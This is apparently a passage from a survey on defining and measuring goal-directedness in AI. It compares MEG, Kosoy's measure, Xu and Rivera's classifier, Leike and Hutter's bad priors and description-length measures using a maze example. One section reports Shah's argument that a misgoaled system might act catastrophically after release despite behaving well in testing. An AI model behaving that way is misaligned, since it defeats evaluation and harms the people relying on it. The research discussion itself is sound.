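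Doubling the utility function halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the utility function doesn't change the score either, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, and suggest that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This convention would be sensible, but it assumes that systems aren't systematically bad at getting what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't learn from behaviour whether that is true.

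If we don't know the goal, we can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score among them. We can also choose some target variables, such as T, and consider every utility function that depends only on them.

### Restricting the class of goals

The constant goal scores zero for every system. Under this goal, all policies have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random and predicts behaviour no better than chance. Including the constant goal therefore can't raise any system's score, since zero is the minimum, whereas adding it to the experiment of Orseau and colleagues could have made a random walker look like an agent.

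The behaviour-copying goal is harder to deal with. A deterministic policy is the only optimal one for its own copying goal, so it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. For example, they say measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful, because that text is its behaviour.

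This restriction only partly substitutes for the use of complexity in other definitions. In the open part of a maze, each move leads to a different cell, so the list of cells a system visits also records its moves. If a goal can depend on the whole list, it can reward exactly the path that the system takes, which brings back the copying goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' experiments use goals that give each state a fixed score. That rules out most copying, but "always go up" can still get nearly the maximum score. Suppose the system always starts in the same open column, and the goal gives a point for each step spent in its top cell. Going straight up is the single fastest route, and pushing against the wall is the only way to stay there. The goal predicts every relevant move, so the system scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at almost every step. The system that plans a route to a target can't score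 higher. MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it makes no difference that a 20-bit rule predicts the moves just as well. The Bayesian comparison of agents with devices takes such a rule into account, and so does Kosoy's measure, under which "always go up" can't score above 20 bits.

The choice of variables can also hide a goal, so a low score doesn't show that a system has none. If the only variable is whether the mouse goes left or right, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores zero, because it goes to each side half the time and no preference for one side predicts its moves. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide.

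The reference machine plays a similar role in definitions based on description length, since it determines which goals count as simple. The invariance constant limits how much the choice of machine can matter, but no such limit applies to a poor choice of variables. For example, the mouse would still score zero for a preference between left and right after a million trials.

### Walking along a cliff

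MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a four-by-ten grid called CliffWorld. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. At each step, wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment varied how often a policy that usually picks the best move picks a random one instead. The second used optimal policies and made the goal region longer. Each policy got one score for the actual reward function and another for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

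| Policy | Score for the actual reward, in nats | Score for the best goal found, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random move 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random move 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random move 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
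| Random move 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

More randomness lowers both scores, as it should. A longer goal region mostly lowers the score for the actual reward, since more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rises slightly for the longest region. The score for the best goal found stays high because the system heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. With four goal squares, the narrower goal scores nearly twice as much as the actual one. The highest-scoring goal is therefore not the system's real goal here, just as the wasp in the sugar-water trap did not want to end up there.

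With one goal square, the best goal found scores lower than the actual reward. The neural network can settle on a utility function that scores higher than similar ones but not the highest overall, so its score is a lower bound on the maximum.

Most surprisingly, making 10 per cent of the moves random cuts the score for the actual reward from 37.8 to 2.4, if the two experiments used comparable settings. This is probably because maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A wrong step beside the cliff can lose ten points or more, but these systems were as likely to take one as to make a harmless mistake. To fit that behaviour, β has to be so low that the model predicts mistakes everywhere. The error model of Orseau and colleagues, which treats all mistakes as equally likely, would fit these systems better, although it fits human chess players badly.

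MEG also counts only the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid.

### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The paper argues that definitions based on compression may still count the rock as an agent, because they look only at actual behaviour.

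This objection works against the claim that a system is an agent whenever its behaviour is optimal for a short goal, but it's less of a problem for the more careful definitions. "Stay put" describes the rock's behaviour and is at least as short as any goal we could attribute to it, so a Bayesian comparison needn't favour the agent. The rock's score on Kosoy's measure also can't exceed the few bits needed to describe its policy.

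The rock is a bigger problem for MEG. Suppose rocks come in 100 sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we treat this rock's size as a decision, it is the single best choice and scores ln 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.69 for the mouse that always gets the cheese. A random choice would have blocked the pipe only one time in 100, but that doesn't show that anything chose the rock for its size.

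*Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy when its actions had different effects. A wider pipe wouldn't change the rock, so the rock isn't an agent. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares on ice and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right and 0.3 by going left. If we usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

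This test works even for a single yes-or-no choice. It can also show which outcome matters to a system, because an agent adapts when we change how its actions affect that outcome and has no reason to adapt otherwise. But we have to let the system learn about the change, because a mouse that doesn't adapt may have no interest in cheese or may just not have noticed the change.

The definition also has some odd consequences. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt if we rewire the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't.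 By this standard, AlphaGo's policy network wouldn't be an agent after training, although it is one of the clearest cases for the view that a goal is a short description of behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise its algorithm for depending on how we draw the diagram. The algorithm finds an agent only if we include special variables for the mechanisms behind ordinary ones, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses, but we can describe the same situation without them. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. They concede that testing behaviour under changed conditions might separate true goals from ones that predict well only by coincidence, and leave this extension of MEG to future work.

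### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how likely a policy is to serve a randomly chosen goal. They consider three ways to draw a policy at random. The first makes every policy equally likely. The second draws a reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward in most states.

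A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. For example,

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{reward drawn first})}{P(\pi\mid\text{policy drawn directly})}=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where q is the probability that the policy came from the first method, if both methods were equally likely at the start. In an environment with ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 policies, so drawing one directly gives each a probability of about one in a million. If drawing a reward function first produces a certain policy once in 1,000 tries, its G is about 1,000. Calculating such probabilities exactly is rarely practical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate q from examples.

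This definition depends on the share of all reward functions that a policy does well on, so trivial goals have little effect. A random draw almost never produces the constant reward function, and every policy has a copying reward, so having one doesn't distinguish a policy from the others.

G may be closer to a measure of foresight, though. Suppose each move in each state has its own random reward and the future doesn't matter. Each of the four moves is then equally likely to be the best one in any state, so every policy has a G of 1. Policies can differ in G only because some moves lead to better opportunities later.

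The third method uses sparsity instead of simplicity, and Xu and Rivera mention a simplicity prior like Kosoy's as an alternative. The two can give very different results. A reward in 100 randomly chosen cells of the 10,000-cell maze is sparse, but it takes about 800 bits to specify. A short program can compute a reward that falls steadily with distance from the exit, even though that reward isn't sparse. That reward also leads to the same shortest routes as a single reward at the exit, so we can't always tell from a policy whether the reward behind it was sparse.

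Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. They computed an optimal policy for half of them and gave the other half random policies. The feature that best separated the two groups was how often a policy stayed where it was, followed by the number of other states it could reach and how far it was from ending up in a loop. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and keep more states within reach, which earlier work had linked to seeking power. Combining these features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than a simple statistical classifier.

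They also fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text, as a stand-in for a sparse reward, and others learned from every token. A classifier was then used to tell the two kinds apart from their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it runs. It still separated them when the models had been trained on a different set of problems, and models that had learned from ten tokens fell in between. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace. But every copy was learning to predict text, so it's unclear whether copies that learned from fewer tokens had more of a goal.

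### Objections to measuring goals at all

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, criticises both MEG and the attempt to find goals inside a network. One of its examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving, including wandering at random, is equally good at getting cheese, so the paper concludes that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

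But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, but adds that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed at all. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that the result depends on how we model the situation, but if all policies have the same expected utility, the score is again zero.

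MEG can't distinguish a system that has no goal from one that has no chance of achieving its goal. For example, a prisoner who longs to leave a locked cell scores zero for that goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial solution by comparing a system's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. A model that is bad at measuring blocks could therefore build a poor tower and still score 1 if it did its best. This method requires us to know the task and the relevant abilities in advance, so we can't use it to discover an unknown goal.

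Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues make the problem precise by proving that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. If eating cheese is the mouse's only way to affect its hunger, its MEG score for ending hunger can never be higher than its score for eating cheese. For ending hunger to score higher, we would have to offer the mouse some other food.

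The paper also considers two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what each believes about the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal diagram then contains a loop and that the calculation becomes intractable. We could avoid the loop by treating one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's environment, but this would give misleading results if that mouse changed its strategy in response to the other.

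One objection to looking inside a system for its goals is that systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one mechanism may miss another. Another is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese.

To test the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the task leaves no readable trace, because running each network on a few well-chosen inputs would probably have revealed its task. The weights probably contained the information in a form the probe couldn't use. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations rather than raw weights,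 and it examined fine-tuned versions of a single model, which are much easier to compare than networks trained separately.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it, and they recommend watching how AI agents behave in realistic simulations. MacDermott and colleagues had already made a similar point by describing MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides.

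### The state of the definition in 2026

In September 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for other mathematicians. Levine (2026) asks what exactly increases from a thermostat to a chess engine to a human being, and treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as still needed. Until we have one, he suggests, we can at least measure an AI system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes about half the time. Time horizon tracks how capable a system is at carrying out tasks, but doesn't define what a goal is.

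Levine describes two starting points for a definition. In economics, an agent has a utility function and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. In theoretical neuroscience, an agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make them come true. An animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and looks for warmth. The formula

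$$u=\sum_t\log g(x_t),$$

where x_t is the observation at step t, translates between the two, much as Wentworth's code lengths do for outcomes. The second approach also values information for its own sake. Like Wentworth's equivalence, neither approach by itself tells us which systems have goals.

Levine also discusses what we can learn from an agent's behaviour if we already know its goal. Suppose treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients with a certain condition and 20 per cent of those without it, while treatment B cures half of each group. An agent that wants as many cures as possible should switch from B to A when the chance that a patient has the condition passes 43 per cent. If it switches at 60 per cent, we can infer that its estimates of the cure rates are different, and it might think that B cures 62 per cent of patients. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt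 that extends this idea. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, and we know its utility function, then its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to it.

This stops working if we know neither the goal nor the beliefs. The agent that switches at 60 per cent might have accurate estimates and dislike A's side effects. Levine states that, without further assumptions, we can't recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a related result, that any gap between an agent's internal model and its real environment strictly limits what we can infer about its goals. Levine's open problem on this topic is how many experiments we need to recover an agent's model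 of the world when we already know its utility function.

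## Relativised complexity: what a description may take for granted

In Levine's open problem, the observer is given the agent's utility function, and the question is how much work remains. Description lengths also depend on what is given. The target-seeking policy in the maze takes 1,014 bits to describe when the layout is given. It would take about 14 bits if the planner were given too, and it could take more than 16,000 if the description had to include the layout. Anyone who says that a goal is a short description of behaviour therefore has to say what the description may take for granted.

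### The reference machine

Every description length depends on a programming language, and the invariance constant c can be larger than any difference we care about in a single case. Naming the target takes 14 bits and "always go up" takes 20, but another language could reverse that order. Even the difference between 20 bits for "always go up" and 1,014 for the whole target-seeking policy could reverse, because the policy might take only 15 bits on a machine with a built-in planning command. The difference between the target-seeking policy and a patternless table depends less on the language, because it grows with the maze while c stays fixed.

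Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter meant to apply to all kinds of systems (*Universal Intelligence*, 2007), is much more sensitive than K to the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that its scores are not as stable as K, even though a new machine changes the weight of each environment, 2^−K(μ), by at most a constant factor.

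Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, the average of all computable environments weighted by a Solomonoff prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from π. Leike and Hutter call this fate "hell". They combine the two environments into a new mixture:

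$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as universal as the old one. ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. If we scale rewards so that the most an agent can get is 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because it leads to hell unless ξ is the right description. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever its expected reward exceeds ε.

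With ε = 0.01, AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would do nothing as long as it expected doing nothing to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. This makes the scores meaningless. If π is bad enough, an AIXI built on the new mixture scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the old one. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some mixture.

Solomonoff's prediction method avoids this problem because the next symbol arrives whatever the method predicted. An agent's actions affect what it sees, so a bad prior can keep it from ever seeing the evidence against that prior. Leike and Hutter describe an agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. AIXI can stick to this policy if its prior makes it very probable that any deviation will end all future reward, even though it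 could earn 1/2 on average by guessing at random.

They also build a machine on which every policy does equally well, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits. If the agent's actions are 0 and 1, each extra bit determines whether the machine flips the action at that step. Since both values of each bit are equally likely, the agent's choices don't change what it should expect. This is much like giving the agent a constant goal.

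Leike and Hutter's bounds suggest that we couldn't exclude such machines by allowing only "natural" ones, between which short compilers exist. With ε = 0.01, it takes only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the one with the threat of hell. Running that machine on the ordinary one takes enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which needn't be many if π is as simple as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, and failed because the probability distribution he needed doesn't exist.

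Kosoy claims that her measure g, in contrast, shifts only by a constant. We can check this for the 2023 version. We attribute the machine M, which represents the system's beliefs, to the system itself, so M stays the same when we change the language in which we count bits. The change can alter K(π′) and K(U, M) by at most c bits each, so g shifts by at most 2c. We can still attribute a fear of hell to a system that always goes up, but its g stays below about 20 bits whatever fear we attribute to it. The claim is harder to check for the 2020 version, where the term for beliefs is an average over environments and a new machine changes the weights in that average.

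A constant shift can still be large. If c is 1,000, we can't rely on g to distinguish "always go up", which scores at most 20, from the target-seeking policy, which scores at most 1,000. Xu and Rivera's scale runs from near zero for random policies to infinity for AIXI. The infinite score is the same on every machine, but a score near zero on one machine could be 2,000 bits on another.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues more radically that complexity depends entirely on vocabulary. He represents a fact as the set of states of the world in which it holds, and a vocabulary as the set of facts that a language can express directly. A statement combines several of these facts, and the complexity of a behaviour is the number of facts in the shortest statement that specifies it. If the vocabulary contains every possible set of states, then the set of states in which a statement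 holds is itself a fact in the vocabulary. One fact can therefore replace a statement of any length, so every behaviour has a complexity of 1.

The proof, however, counts facts rather than bits. The maze has 4^10,000 policies, and if a language has a separate word for each, most of those words must be nearly 20,000 bits long. Dennett's system of six letters for six frames looked efficient because it also left out the bits that a name requires. Bennett's argument therefore shows only that a vocabulary determines which behaviours get short names. "It wants to win at the game of go" is nine words long only because English already has words for winning and for Go.

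Bennett also tries to explain why simple descriptions tend to predict well in practice. He thinks the property that matters is weakness, meaning that a statement excludes as little as possible. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak policies instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. If a vocabulary is finite, and natural selection or a similar process has favoured versatility, weak statements will tend to have short forms. People may have short words for goals because they have always had to predict one another in unfamiliar situations.

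### The environment

Suppose exactly one route connects any two cells of the maze. The moves that lead to the target then run through every open passage, so a list of the moves contains the entire layout. Most layouts of this kind take more than 16,000 bits to describe. Without D, the target-seeking policy is therefore nearly as complex as a patternless table, although almost all of that complexity comes from the walls. Using K(π|D) reduces the policy's complexity to at most 1,014 bits and leaves the patternless table's at 20,000.

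Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, also separates the complexity of actions from the complexity of policies, but does so to measure how difficult a task is. In one of his examples, an agent earns rewards by repeating patternless observations, so it has complex actions but a trivial policy, much like the follower described earlier. He therefore measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of policies rather than of actions.

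He also proves a result about what happens when the environment includes the reward function. Let μ be such an environment, t the number of steps and A the set of action sequences that earn the most reward. Then

$$K(A\mid\mu)\le K(t)+O(1).$$

A short program can simulate every sequence of t actions in μ and keep the best ones. For a million steps, the description would need only about 30 bits plus the length of this program, however complicated μ is. If D includes the rewards as well as the layout, the goal therefore adds no bits to the description and can't explain anything. For K(π|D) to be useful, D has to leave out the system's goal.

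D also has to leave out the system itself. If D included the wiring diagram of the robot in the maze, we could work out every move from it, and K(π|D) would be a few bits even if the robot stored a patternless table. So we have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

False beliefs also make a policy's description longer. Suppose the system plans perfectly but uses a map on which ten walls are out of date. The maze has about 20,000 places where a wall could be, so specifying each error takes roughly 15 bits, and the policy takes about 1,164 bits instead of 1,014. One missing wall can change hundreds of moves, so a description of the map's errors is usually much shorter than a list of the mistaken moves. We could avoid the extra 150 bits by granting the system's own map instead of the true layout. But since suitable beliefs can make any behaviour optimal, we would have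 to limit how far the granted map may differ from the real one.

### A planner or an oracle

If we also take the planner as given, the description only has to name the target and call the planner. This takes about 14 bits, nearly all of which specify the goal. This seems to be what people mean when they say a chess program "just wants to win". They leave out how to win because they assume the listener can work it out.

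The length of a description depends heavily on which planner it may take for granted. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner ignores the goal and always returns one particular policy, so describing that policy given the planner takes no bits. We could require the same planner for every system, but systems differ in skill. If the planner plays chess perfectly, describing an average player means listing thousands of departures from perfect play, whereas a planner that looks three moves ahead might predict that player quite well.

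For planning that no program can do, we need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. If A is an oracle and T^A is the reference machine with access to it, the complexity of x relative to A is

$$K^{A}(x)=\min_p\{|p| : T^{A}(p)=x\}.$$

Conditional complexity gives a program a finite string, but an oracle can supply infinitely many answers, including some that no program can work out. For example, a halting oracle determines whether any given program will ever stop. With it, we could compute K(x), because we could skip the programs that never stop.

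Kosoy's g can be large because "the best policy for U, given beliefs M" is a short description that no program can carry out. Suppose an oracle called Opt takes programs for U and M and a history, and returns the best next action. If π* is the resulting policy, then

$$K^{\mathrm{Opt}}(\pi^{*})\le K(U,M)+c,$$

where c is the length of the instructions for using the oracle. No policy does better than π* by the standard of U and M. So whatever system we are measuring, some program of at most K(U, M) + c bits does at least as well. If rival policies may use Opt, no system can have a g above c. Even AIXI's score drops from infinity to c, because relative to this oracle AIXI is hardly more complex than its goal and beliefs.

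The gap would return if the environments could use the oracle too, because the argument that no program can plan perfectly would then apply to programs that use Opt as well. The size of g therefore depends on how much computing power the policies have compared with the environments.

### A limit on time

No real system has an oracle, and the planner in the maze is an ordinary program. For such a system, the two-sided bound keeps the complexity of the behaviour within about a planner's length of the complexity of the goal. But the bound assumes that we have time to run the planner. Let

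$$K_b(x\mid y)=\min_p\{|p| : T(p,y)=x\text{ within }b\text{ steps}\}.$$

With a small enough b, a policy can be expensive even if its goal is cheap.

Running time needs a hard limit, because adding its logarithm to the description length, as Levin's Kt does, makes little difference here. A planner that works outwards from the target visits each of the 10,000 cells once and might take 100,000 steps to fill in every move, which would add 17 bits to the 1,014.

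Suppose instead that a program has 100 steps to produce each move, and no time to prepare. In a winding maze, the route from a typical cell to the target may pass through thousands of others, so the program can't trace it in time. It has to store the moves, which takes up to 20,000 bits. (In an open grid, it could just step towards the target, a rule that takes only a few bits more than the target's name.)

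Whether a time limit includes preparation can matter as much as the limit itself. The policy of the chess network described earlier takes at most 50,000 bytes to describe if training time does not count, but a program that has only the few seconds between moves may need most of the network's billion bytes of parameters.

Hernández-Orallo notes that his own bound can fail once a measure includes time. If we knew the rules of chess and how the opponent would reply, we could find the quickest win given unlimited time, but finding it in practice would still be hard. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well, then adapts the definition to include computation time, along the lines of Levin's Kt. This difficulty is close to the quantity from which Kosoy subtracts the description length of the goal, and her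 bounded version also takes computation into account. But these quantities measure how hard a task is, which doesn't tell us whether a particular system is trying to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that including computation time doesn't help us find out which goal a system has either.

The size of the time budget is also hard to justify. Suppose the system in the maze plans as it moves. If we give the describer as much time for each move as the system takes, a 1,014-bit program can do the same planning, so the policy has a short description again. The description is long only when the describer has less time than the system. A faster computer would therefore shorten the description without changing the system.

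### The observer

In jbkjr's retelling of a thought experiment by Dennett, superintelligent Martians arrive on Earth and predict human society from physics alone, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. They would see us as we see thermostats. A planner would save these Martians nothing, because they have the physical details and, unlike us, the time to calculate the consequences. Dennett still says they miss a real pattern, which they would see if they looked for beliefs and desires.

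Knowledge matters as well as computing power. A commenter on jbkjr's post describes a program that prints every number that meets 20 conditions, unless it falls under one of 300 exceptions. This hardly seems like a goal, but we are more willing to call it one if we learn that the program exists to comply with some law. Conditional complexity explains this reaction. If each condition or exception takes 30 bits, the goal takes 9,600 bits to describe without the text of the law, but someone who has the text can describe it as "comply with this". Rohin Shah similarly expects programmers to treat laptops as people less often than others do, because programmers understand how laptops work.

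*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. On its account, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition requires a prior decision about what counts as meeting it, and the paper calls the four decisions together a reference frame. For example, the boundary of a learning system with a neural network could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. In the terms used here, moving the early layers outside the boundary adds them to D and may shorten the description of the policy.

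Everything fits some goal (a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock), so we need another principle to pick out the meaningful goals. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a meaningful goal nearly always depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

They are probably right that we have to choose, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. They themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. They also describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. Description length gives us part of such a definition, and some choices turn out to matter much less than others. A new reference machine changes K by at most c. Granting a string y can lower the complexity of a policy by at most about K(y), since

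$$K(\pi)\le K(\pi\mid y)+K(y)+O(1).$$

Taking a 1,000-bit planner for granted shortens a description by at most about 1,000 bits if computation time is unlimited. Oracles and time limits have no comparable bound, so observers who choose different ones can disagree about complexity by arbitrarily large amounts.

Researchers on "as-if" agency accept the dependence on an observer from the start. They ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether some systems really are agents. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it. The interpretation assigns a set of beliefs to each internal state and a goal to the whole system. When an input arrives, the next internal state must be one assigned the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give, and the system's outputs must be optimal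 for the goal given those beliefs.

These requirements exclude many interpretations, but they concern only the system, not its real surroundings. An interpretation can therefore be consistent even if every belief it attributes to the system is false. For example, a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing a hidden world.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* drops the internal states and considers only behaviour. Its agents try to succeed at least once and can't see whether they have, so the beliefs attributed to them can be odd. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step. Success takes it to world X, where action A would bring another success, and failure takes it to world Y, where only action B would bring success. Since it can't tell which world it is in, it should choose B, because in X it already has all it wanted. An observer who sees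 it choose B might conclude that it believes it is in Y, even though it is probably in X. The paper counts this as a permissible attribution, along with many others that fit the same behaviour.

Any deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore doubt that agents can be distinguished in principle from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues attempted. Their doubt is justified if every consistent interpretation counts equally, but we can rank interpretations by description length once we fix a machine and decide what else a description may take for granted. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* suggests that limits on an agent's resources could provide a ranking.

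An agent's limits, such as a lack of memory, change what a goal can explain. Among all possible policies, only a deterministic one can be the single best policy for a goal. But McGregor and colleagues consider a driver who can't remember which junctions he has already passed. Among policies without memory, the single best one for him is random. The goal therefore singles out his behaviour only if the observer takes his lack of memory for granted.

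Rohin Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but says it can't support arguments about risks from AI. Those arguments claim that having the wrong goal will cause a system to do something catastrophic after its release that it never did in testing. If having a goal only means that we can predict the system well by assuming one, then all our evidence comes from situations in which nothing catastrophic happened. Shah asks why that assumption should keep working in a situation where it predicts human extinction. He thinks we would need other evidence, such as how the system works inside or what kinds of behaviour its training favours.

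jbkjr replied that we could require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new situations as well. This would take further assumptions about the system's design, but the intentional stance would still tell us what those assumptions have to establish. Shah agreed.

Description length can't always distinguish between goals that predict the same observed behaviour. Suppose every maze in which we test a system has a green square at the exit. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green square" then predict the same moves, and their lengths may differ by only a few bits, a difference that a change of universal machine could reverse. K(π|D) is defined for the whole policy π, including what the system would do if the green square were somewhere else, which we haven't observed.

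### What a free planner saves in the maze

The table completes the maze example by adding a fourth policy, whose moves look patternless but come from a 200-bit program that runs for a very long time. "No search" means a program has 100 steps for each move and no time to prepare. In the last column, a program may also call the planner, and each call counts as one step.

| Policy | Bits given D | Given D and the planner | Given D, no search | Given D, no search except by the planner |
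|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the target | at most 1,014 | about 14 | up to 20,000 | about 14 |
| "Always go up" | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Patternless table | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Output of the slow 200-bit program | about 200 | about 200 | up to 20,000 | up to 20,000 |

The difference between the last two columns could serve as a measure of agency. If P is the planner and b the time limit, it is

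$$S_b(\pi)=K_b(\pi\mid D)-K_b^{P}(\pi\mid D),$$

the number of bits that a planner saves someone who has no time to plan. It comes to as much as 19,986 for the system that goes to the target and about zero for the other three. This is an inference from the maze example, not a published theorem.

Other differences in the table work less well. With unlimited time, the planner saves 1,000 bits for the target-seeking policy and nothing for the others. This puts the policies in the right order, but the saving can't grow with the maze. If we limit the time only when the planner is missing, we subtract the second column of numbers from the third, and the slow program scores up to 19,800 even though it has no goal.

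We need to protect the measure against contrived planners and goals. A planner that contained the patternless table would save nearly 20,000 bits, so we should subtract the planner's own length. The contrived planner then saves nothing, while the target-seeking policy still saves up to 18,986 bits. We also have to apply the time limit to the goal. Otherwise, we could give the planner the goal of copying the slow program, and the slow calculation wouldn't count towards the limit.

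Mistakes reduce the score gradually. If the system makes a wrong move in 100 of the 10,000 cells, listing those moves takes about 960 bits, and the planner still saves around 19,000 bits before we subtract its length. Unlike K, K_b is computable, since we can stop any program that exceeds the time limit, but there are far too many programs to try, so in practice we would have to estimate it. Changing the reference machine shifts S_b by a constant only if we also adjust the time limit, because one machine may need many steps to simulate a single step of another.

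S_b also depends on how much planning a goal requires. In an open grid, a short rule for stepping towards the target does nearly as well as the planner, so the same system with the same goal would score only a few dozen bits. A thermostat would score about zero in any room.
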